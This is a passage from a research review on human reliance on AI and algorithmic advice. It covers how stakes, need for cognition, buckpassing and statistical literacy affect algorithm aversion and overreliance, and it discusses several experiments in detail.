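In the 2023 experiment, the services with grave consequences were not consistently the more subjective ones. Finding a romantic match seems more subjective than reading a scan, but it was in the trivial group, where people used the algorithm more. How much a service needed human skills made no significant difference (p = 0.994). Logg and colleagues found that people gave an algorithm more weight than other people even when predicting romantic attraction, a highly subjective task. In the 2026 experiment,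 the task was the same in both groups, so its subjectivity cannot account for the difference between them.

### The hope of a perfect answer

Berkeley Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti suggested in 2020 that people care much more about the difference between a perfect answer and a slightly wrong one than about the difference between a bad error and a very bad one. This would make them prefer whichever method seems to offer the best chance of a near-perfect answer, even if its average error is larger.

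Suppose a human forecaster is exactly right 40% of the time and 30 units off otherwise, while an algorithm is always 15 units off. The human's average error is 0.6 × 30 = 18 units, so the algorithm is better. But suppose people feel each error in proportion to its square root. The average felt error is then 0.6 × √30 = 3.3 for the human and √15 = 3.9 for the algorithm, so a person would choose the human.

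Grave consequences might strengthen this preference if people feel that only a perfect answer will do when a life is at stake. Dietvorst and colleagues list the desire for perfect forecasts among the explanations for why people reject algorithms that scholars had offered for decades with little evidence.

But in both Filiz experiments the outcome was either success or failure, and the algorithm was more likely to succeed, so a person who wanted perfection should have chosen it. The explanation works only if participants took the 60% as an average across consultants and hoped theirs would be exceptional, while assuming that a program always performs at its average. This would be easy to test by telling participants that both rates apply to the specific adviser they will use.

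Of these four explanations, blame best fits the 2026 result because it alone directly predicts a change when only the size of the consequences changes. However, the experiment did not test this explanation. The other three may matter more outside the laboratory, where grave decisions usually also seem more personal and people seldom know the success rates.

### Evidence that gravity makes no difference

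Not every experiment finds more aversion when consequences are serious. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova had people read about algorithms whose errors had smaller or larger consequences for the person affected, such as wrongly losing the chance of a job or a loan. According to Filiz and colleagues, the size of the consequences did not affect how strongly participants demanded that the algorithm be improved. However, someone can want an algorithm fixed without refusing to use it. Participants also had no way to see that the algorithm was the better option and no payment that depended on their answer, so the experiment concerns aversion only in the loose sense.

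A student dissertation on investment advice is closer to the question. It used the judge-advisor procedure with 384 people, who read about either a low-risk or a high-risk investment and said what share of their own or someone else's savings they would put into it. The recommendation came from either a human financial adviser or an AI system. People gave the human more weight (0.61 compared with 0.45), but the stakes made almost no difference to either:

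| Adviser | Weight of advice, lower stakes | Weight of advice, higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Human | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The savings were imaginary, and participants reduced the difference in stakes by investing 42% of the savings in the low-risk case and only 25% in the high-risk one. The advice also stayed close to each person's first answer, so accepting it never required a big change. All of this would make an effect of stakes harder to detect.

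The difference from the Filiz results may also be due to how much control people kept. The investors could accept as much or as little of the advice as they liked, whereas the students in the Filiz experiments had to hand over the decision completely. People may be willing to consult an AI system on a grave matter but not to let it decide. If so, the Filiz results are better evidence about delegating to AI than about reading its answers, which is what most chatbot users do.

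### When aversion looks like careful checking

People may take longer to decide because they are thinking harder about the advice or because they are uneasy about its source. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) shows how similar these two causes can look.

In each of two experiments, 46 people judged 196 X-ray images twice, once in each half of the session. A label above each image gave a verdict, such as "AI: Fractured", and participants pressed a key to agree or disagree. The advice supposedly came from AI in one half and from either fellow participants (first experiment) or trained radiologists (second experiment) in the other. It was right about two-thirds of the time in the first experiment and 60% in the second.

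People took 90 milliseconds longer over AI advice in the first experiment and 47 milliseconds longer in the second. To find out why, the researchers fitted a model in which people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold and then respond. The delay could have come from a higher threshold (response caution), slower gathering of evidence or a weaker initial leaning towards agreement. The label affected neither how fast people gathered evidence nor their initial leaning. The results suggest that people had a higher threshold for AI advice, and high stakes can also raise this threshold.

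The evidence for the higher threshold was good in the first experiment and weak in the second. The table gives the estimated probability that the threshold was higher for AI advice than for human advice, where 50% would mean no evidence either way:

| Advice and response | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice, agreed | 99% | 82% |
| Right advice, disagreed | 82% | 31% |
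| Wrong advice, agreed | 94% | 70% |
| Wrong advice, disagreed | 93% | 83% |

A programming error may have contributed to the first result. It made the AI advice slightly less accurate than the human advice (64% against 67%), so people may have had a small reason to be more careful with the AI. In the second experiment, where the two were equally accurate, the delay was about half as long. Van Maanen and colleagues had expected it to grow because they were now comparing AI with experts instead of other participants. They describe the effect as small and call for replication. People's general tendency to agree with advice, whatever its source, was 5 to 30 times larger.

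Despite their extra caution, people were no better at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. They took longer and, if anything, did slightly worse. In the first experiment, they agreed with AI and human advice about equally often. In the second, the only difference was that they accepted correct advice about images without a fracture slightly less often when it came from AI (88%) than when it came from radiologists (92%).

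The researchers did not vary the stakes, so the experiments cannot show whether grave consequences add to this caution. They do show why a study of stakes that uses only AI advice could be hard to interpret. Suppose a hospital tells doctors that some scans come from patients with a suspected fatal disease, and the doctors then take longer and accept fewer of the AI's suggestions. They may be examining the scans more closely, or they may equally be reluctant to let a machine influence a grave decision and would have accepted the same suggestions from a colleague.

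### An experiment to separate the two

An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by varying the stakes, the label on the advice and whether the advice is right. Half of the participants would face lower stakes and half higher. All of them would judge cases that they can check with some effort, such as mazes or short calculations. The same advice would be labelled "AI system" or "human expert", and participants would know that the two are equally accurate.

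Suppose that with lower stakes people accept 85% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, whichever label it has. The possible reactions to higher stakes would then leave different patterns. The figures are made up to illustrate them:

| Reaction to higher stakes | Right AI advice accepted | Wrong AI advice accepted | Right human advice accepted | Wrong human advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
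| No change | 85% | 50% | 85% | 50% |
| Careful checking of all advice | 88% | 30% | 88% | 30% |
| Wariness of all advice | 70% | 35% | 70% | 35% |
| Aversion to AI in grave matters | 70% | 35% | 85% | 50% |
| Careful checking of AI advice only | 88% | 30% | 85% | 50% |

A study that recorded only how often people accepted wrong AI advice would find a fall in every row but the first. Including correct advice makes it possible to tell whether people are checking the advice or simply rejecting it, and labelling some advice as human shows whether their reaction depends on the advice coming from AI. The effort explanation predicts that people will check all advice carefully, because accepting a human's answer saves as much thinking as accepting a machine's.

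The stakes should also vary in two ways, because the results so far suggest that the two may work differently. Some participants would have more money to gain or lose, and others would read about graver consequences for the same pay. If more money led to better checking and descriptions of graver consequences led to aversion, that would partly reconcile the maze experiment with the results from Filiz and colleagues. Recording decision times would help show whether people who accept less advice also spend longer on it.

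Such an experiment has to be large. Researchers would need about 310 participants, each making one choice, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one in the 2026 experiment (17% compared with 31%). That is roughly twice as many as took part. They would need about 1,250 to have the same chance of showing that higher stakes change reactions to AI advice by 14 percentage points more than reactions to human advice. Having each person judge several dozen cases would reduce the number. But people who keep seeing wrong advice soon learn to distrust the adviser, so the researchers would have to withhold feedback or analyse the early cases separately.

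## Need for cognition and who defers to AI advice

Need for cognition is a psychological measure of how much a person enjoys thinking. People who enjoy it more have less to gain from an AI system that thinks for them, so the effort explanation should fit them less well. Averaging over everyone in an experiment can hide this difference.

John Cacioppo and Richard Petty published the standard questionnaire for need for cognition in 1982. It had 34 statements, which they and a colleague cut to 18 in 1984. People rate how well each one describes them. Some statements express a liking for mental effort, such as preferring complicated problems to simple ones or wanting a life full of puzzles. Others express the opposite, such as thinking no harder than necessary, and agreeing with these lowers the score. Researchers who study AI advice often use only four to six of the statements to save time.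 A shorter questionnaire measures the trait less precisely, so the trait's links with behaviour tend to look weaker than they are.

Need for cognition is how much people enjoy thinking. It differs from intelligence, which concerns how well they reason, and from expertise, since someone may happily spend an hour on a problem they lack the knowledge to solve. It also differs from trust in AI, since a person can enjoy thinking and still believe that a chatbot is usually right. When Shaw and Nave measured need for cognition, reasoning ability, trust in AI and the desire for definite answers in the same people, the correlations ranged from −0.19 to 0.18, so no two measures shared more than about 4% of their variation.

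### Why the trait could lower or raise reliance

Need for cognition could increase or decrease reliance on AI. People who enjoy thinking may check an AI system's answers more often and so follow fewer wrong ones. They may also be more interested in the system's advice and so make more use of it when it is good.

Both predictions follow from the accept-check-ignore model if need for cognition makes thinking feel less unpleasant. In the earlier example, checking an answer felt as bad as losing 10 cents and was worthwhile if an error cost more than $1. If checking feels only as bad as losing 4 cents, it is worthwhile if an error costs more than 40 cents. In the other example, people had already given their own answer, and considering the advice was worthwhile if an error cost more than 50 cents. If considering it feels only as bad as losing 4 cents, it is worthwhile if an error costs more than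 20 cents.

Now suppose an error costs 45 cents. People high in need for cognition will check the AI's answer if they see it first, and consider it if they have already given their own. Other people will take the easier option, which is to accept the AI's answer in the first case and keep their own in the second. Need for cognition therefore lowers reliance on the AI when people see its answer first and raises it when they answer first.

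Thinking can also produce errors, so it may not help as both predictions assume. In memory experiments, people high in need for cognition are more likely to "remember" a word that was never on a list, such as "chair" after reading "table" and "legs", apparently because they think more about how the words are related. Someone who thinks hard about a chatbot's fluent explanation of a wrong answer could likewise come up with more reasons to believe the answer.

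### Asking less often

The puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave mostly support the first prediction. In the first experiment, 238 students and other visitors to a university laboratory could consult a chatbot that was wrong about half the time. The table gives odds ratios for people who scored one standard deviation higher on each measure. A ratio above 1 means that they showed a behavior more often, and a ratio below 1 means less often.

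| Measure | Asking the chatbot | Being right when the chatbot was wrong | Following wrong advice after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.74 (not significant) |
| Reasoning ability | 0.70 (not significant) | 1.96 | 0.23 |
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 0.36 | 3.47 |

Suppose someone has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle when the chatbot is wrong. An odds ratio of 1.86 raises that chance to 44%, about as much as a similar difference in reasoning ability does. But people high in need for cognition seem to have benefited at least partly because they asked the chatbot less often and so saw fewer wrong answers. The experiment found no clear sign that they were better at resisting the chatbot once they had asked it. Reasoning ability had a much clearer effect after people had asked, perhaps because they have to be able to solve a puzzle to see that an answer is wrong.

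Outside the laboratory, people cannot always protect themselves by avoiding the chatbot. For example, a search engine may display an AI answer above its results whether or not they want one.

People who scored higher on *need for cognitive closure*, the desire for definite answers, asked the chatbot about as often as others did, but were more likely to adopt its answer once they had it (odds ratio 2.11).

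A larger analysis found a stronger link between need for cognition and what people do after consulting the chatbot. Shaw and Nave pooled all their experiments, with 1,372 participants, and examined the puzzles on which the chatbot had given people a wrong answer. People followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer 7.1% of the time. Among those who either followed the chatbot or solved the puzzle, a score one standard deviation higher in need for cognition multiplied the odds of following by 0.46, which would lower an 80% chance of following to about 65%. The pooled analysis deserves more weight than the first experiment because it has more data, but it counts a rejection only if the person also solved the puzzle, so part of the effect may come from being better at puzzles.

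Need for cognition also made much less difference than trust in AI to how strongly people's accuracy depended on the chatbot's. Across the pooled experiments, people's odds of answering correctly were about 16 times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. This ratio was 17% lower with each additional standard deviation of need for cognition, but nearly tripled with each additional standard deviation of trust in AI.

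The evidence that people low in need for cognition use the chatbot more is weaker than some of the statistics suggest. In the second experiment, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice averaged 3.36 on need for cognition, compared with 3.57 for the others, and the reported p-value was below one in a billion. But the test has about 2,400 degrees of freedom and only 485 people took part, so it seems to have treated each person's puzzles as if different people had attempted them. Another analysis of the same experiment found only a weak trend (p = 0.10).

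### Using advice more, or no differently

Waggoner and Kennedy found support for the second prediction. People high in need for cognition gave more weight to advice from an algorithm relative to advice from humans. This finding compares advisers, so it does not show that these people relied on advice more overall. They may have thought harder about which adviser was likely to be right. In the experiments by Filiz and colleagues, anyone who did so would have chosen the algorithm.

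Partly because of this finding, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) expected dermatologists high in the trait to trust and use AI advice more. Their paper, *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, also cites work by Brennan and colleagues in which people inclined to analytical thinking were more likely to change a decision after interacting with an algorithm.

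The 223 dermatologists in the study, who had 15.5 years of experience on average, judged 24 sets of images of skin lesions. For each, they moved a slider between "definitely benign" and "definitely malignant", saw where an AI system would put it, and could then move it again. The researchers told them that the system was right about 80% of the time, and it was wrong on five of the 24 cases. Because the dermatologists committed to an answer before seeing the advice, the model predicts that those who enjoy thinking would use the advice more.

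Need for cognition did not measurably predict trust in the system (p = 0.50) or the weight of advice (p = 0.60). Dermatologists relied on the system less if they were more experienced and more if they generally trusted technology.

This result is weaker evidence against an effect of need for cognition than it first appears. One extra point on the five-point questionnaire raised the weight of advice by an estimated 0.010, and the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.05. The average weight was only about 0.1, so an increase of 0.05 would mean that people who scored one point higher gave the advice about 50% more weight. The dermatologists also barely moved their sliders, which left little variation for any trait to explain.

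Küper and colleagues also tested relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, the measures that separate good use of advice from bad. For need for cognition, they report only whether the trait affected these measures through trust, and it did not. The first prediction does not depend on trust, so the reported tests would miss the effect it describes. For example, a dermatologist who enjoys thinking might trust the system as much as a colleague does but look at the lesion again before accepting its verdict.

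The dermatologists may also have differed less in need for cognition than the general public does, since people who dislike mental effort seldom complete long medical training. Looking at an image again also has limited value, because it can't provide the information a dermatologist could get in a clinic by examining the patient or taking a tissue sample.

### Making people think before they accept

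Designers can try to make people think about AI advice when some would not do so on their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed the idea of *cognitive forcing* from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses interrupt a doctor's first impression. Unlike raising the stakes, cognitive forcing changes the steps that lead to a right answer and leaves the reward for it unchanged.

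The researchers recruited 260 people online and analysed the answers of 199. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had less but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with figures for the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. On a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

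Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a note of how confident the system was. Three other designs put something in the way:

- *On demand*: participants had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- *Update*: participants gave their own answer first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. This is the judge-advisor procedure.
- *Wait*: participants saw a message that the system was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds. The researchers expected people to form their own idea in the meantime and compare it with the suggestion.

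The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the researchers analyzed them together. When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced overreliance on its choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. The share of participants who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%, but people without any AI found it 49% of the time.

Forcing did not improve accuracy over all the meals. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Since they did much better on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, these averages imply that their accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the meals where it was right. Participants seem to have grown warier of all advice, like person B in the hotel review example. In the on-demand design, they could also miss good advice by not clicking the button.

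The researchers suspected that forcing would help people who like thinking more than people who do not, because it gives them an occasion to think without supplying the motivation. They split the participants at the median score on a four-statement version of the questionnaire. The table shows which ingredient people chose when the AI was wrong:

| Need for cognition | Design | Right ingredient | AI's ingredient | Another wrong ingredient |
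|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Advice at once | 8% | 77% | 16% |
| High | Forcing | 29% | 57% | 15% |
| Low | Advice at once | 9% | 50% | 38% |
| Low | Forcing | 26% | 37% | 39% |

The fall in overreliance was significant in the high group but not in the low group. People high in the trait also got better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group, where the increase was not significant. Choosing the replacement may have demanded more effort, because the AI's figures were for replacing the wrong ingredient, so participants had to judge carbohydrate and flavour for themselves. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mostly benefits people who are already inclined to think, and could widen the gap between them and others.

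But a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not show that the groups differ. Overreliance fell by 20 percentage points in the high group and 13 in the low group. Judging by the reported statistics, the 7-point difference has a standard error of about 11, so it could easily be due to chance. Relative to its starting level, overreliance fell by about a quarter in both groups. The difference in completely right answers was 6 points, with a standard error of about 4. The experiment offers little evidence that people high in the trait benefit more, though it does not rule this out.

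The table also shows that when participants saw the advice immediately, those high in need for cognition followed wrong advice more often than those low in it (77% compared with 50%). The low group was no better at finding the right ingredient and mostly made different mistakes. Some of its members may have chosen carelessly, which would make them agree with the AI system less often whether it was right or wrong. The high group was much more accurate over all the meals (67% compared with 44%), which suggests that it also made more use of right advice. These results fit the second prediction better than the first, even though the advice was already on the screen and accepting it was the easy option.

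People high in the trait also disliked forcing more. With forcing, their average trust in the system fell from 3.89 to 3.56 out of 5, and their wish to use it often fell from 3.75 to 3.44. Neither rating changed significantly among people low in the trait. Those high in the trait may have noticed more of the AI's errors or felt that they did not need the interruption. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter forms of forcing might suit people low in the trait, who seem to mind forcing less.

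Several later experiments used similar procedures but had no comparison group that saw the advice at once, so they cannot show whether forcing works better for some people than for others. The dermatologists followed the update design, and the puzzle solvers could ask a chatbot for answers when they wanted them. The puzzle experiments do show that people may still accept most wrong answers when they have to ask for them.

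### Passing the buck

Need for cognition describes how much people enjoy thinking hard, but people may also hand a decision to an AI system because deciding makes them anxious. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Passing the Buck to AI*, using a questionnaire based on work by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann on how people habitually cope with the stress of a decision. *Buckpassing* is leaving decisions to others, for example because they seem better informed. *Vigilance* is searching thoroughly and weighing the alternatives before deciding. *Hypervigilance* is deciding in a hurried, anxious way.

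The 810 participants were volunteers from 69 countries who wanted to learn about their own decision-making style. Each judged whether ten statements about food, such as the claim that pregnant women should eat for two, were facts or myths. They could decide alone, look at a verdict from ChatGPT, or look at the verdict and then an explanation. Six of the ten verdicts were right.

People who scored high on buckpassing looked at the verdict for 33% of the statements, compared with 25% for those who scored low. This difference narrowly missed significance after controlling for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and belief in ChatGPT's accuracy (p = 0.06). Buckpassers also said they relied on the AI more. When they opened an explanation, they spent less time on it, whereas vigilant people spent more. These differences in reading time were small, at about 1.2 seconds for each standard deviation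 on either score, compared with an average of 14 seconds.

These habits did not clearly affect accuracy, which was 68% among people high in buckpassing and 71% among people low in it. The experiment also shows that it is hard to infer people's motives from their requests for advice. People with a postgraduate education asked to see the verdict more often than those with at most a high school education, although buckpassing was more common among the less educated. Some people may ask an AI system to avoid a decision, and others to get more information before making it.

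Looking at the AI's verdict was risky in either case. When the verdict was wrong, people who had looked at it were right 23% of the time, compared with 57% for those who had not. When it was right, the figures were 90% and 84%. People may have looked mainly when they were unsure, so the verdict may not have caused the whole difference. Still, about half of the participants agreed with the AI every time they looked.

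### The trait and the stakes together

In persuasion research, personal relevance can make people low in need for cognition weigh arguments they would otherwise ignore. People high in the trait tend to weigh them anyway, so high stakes should narrow the gap between the two groups.

The example used earlier to explain the expected value of control shows when this would happen. The chance of a right answer was 50% without thinking and rose to 70%, 80%, 85% and 87% after one, two, three and four minutes. Suppose that a minute of thought feels like losing 10 cents to a person low in the trait and 2 cents to a person high in it. The best amount of thought for each, up to four minutes, is then:

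| Payment for a right answer | Low in the trait | High in the trait | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 0 minutes, 50% right | 0 minutes, 50% right | 0 points |
| 60 cents | 1 minute, 70% right | 3 minutes, 85% right | 15 points |
| $3 | 3 minutes, 85% right | 4 minutes, 87% right | 2 points |

The gap widens between 5 cents and 60 cents because 60 cents is enough to get only the person high in the trait to think for long. It narrows between 60 cents and $3 because that person has little left to gain from more thought. An experiment that raised the payment from 5 cents to 60 cents could find that higher stakes widen the gap, while one that raised it from 60 cents to $3 could find the opposite, and neither result would contradict the theory. The example also assumes that both people get equally good results from a minute of thought, which may be untrue if people who enjoy thinking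 have had more practice.

The experiments described here do not test this prediction. Shaw and Nave measured need for cognition in the same experiment in which they varied payment and feedback, but they report the effects separately. They did test whether time pressure, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle, changed the relationship between the trait and using the chatbot or following it, and found no significant change in either (p = 0.61 for using it, p = 0.58 for following it). A deadline makes careful thought harder without making the answer more important, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of stakes.

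Mei and colleagues tried to raise the stakes by asking participants to imagine that their answers would go into a leaflet for a children's health organisation. Everyone read the same scenario, so the study had no lower-stakes group for comparison. The theory behind the study suggests that people could also differ in how they respond to high stakes. If high stakes make a decision more stressful, habitual buckpassers may become keener to hand it over and so rely on AI more, while vigilant people may rely on it less. An experiment that reported only the average might then find no change.

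The closest evidence on how personal differences combine with stakes is about *statistical literacy*, the ability to understand and question statistical results, rather than enjoyment of thinking. Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues (2025), in *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making*, asked 1,921 people in 20 countries about their trust in algorithms. In low-stakes scenarios with familiar algorithms, people with higher statistical literacy trusted the algorithms more than others did, but in high-stakes scenarios they trusted them less. Whether the algorithm could be explained did not appear to matter.

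The researchers interpret this as a sign that statistical literacy helps people question an algorithm before an important decision. People who understand averages may know, for instance, that an algorithm that works well overall can still be wrong about one person. If people acted on this distrust, high stakes would reduce reliance most among the statistically literate. That would differ from the pattern in persuasion research, where high stakes have more effect on people who otherwise think little.

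These answers are weak evidence about behaviour, though, because the participants judged scenarios without having to accept or reject any advice, and trust is a poor predictor of what people do. The stakes were also only described. The researchers give choosing music as an everyday use of algorithms, and hiring, criminal justice and self-driving cars as uses with serious consequences. These uses differ in familiarity and moral weight as well as in stakes, as did the six services that Filiz and colleagues compared. And someone can understand statistics well without enjoying mental effort. A statistically literate person who distrusts a hiring algorithm might examine its recommendation carefully or might refuse to use it, and we cannot tell which from a question about trust.
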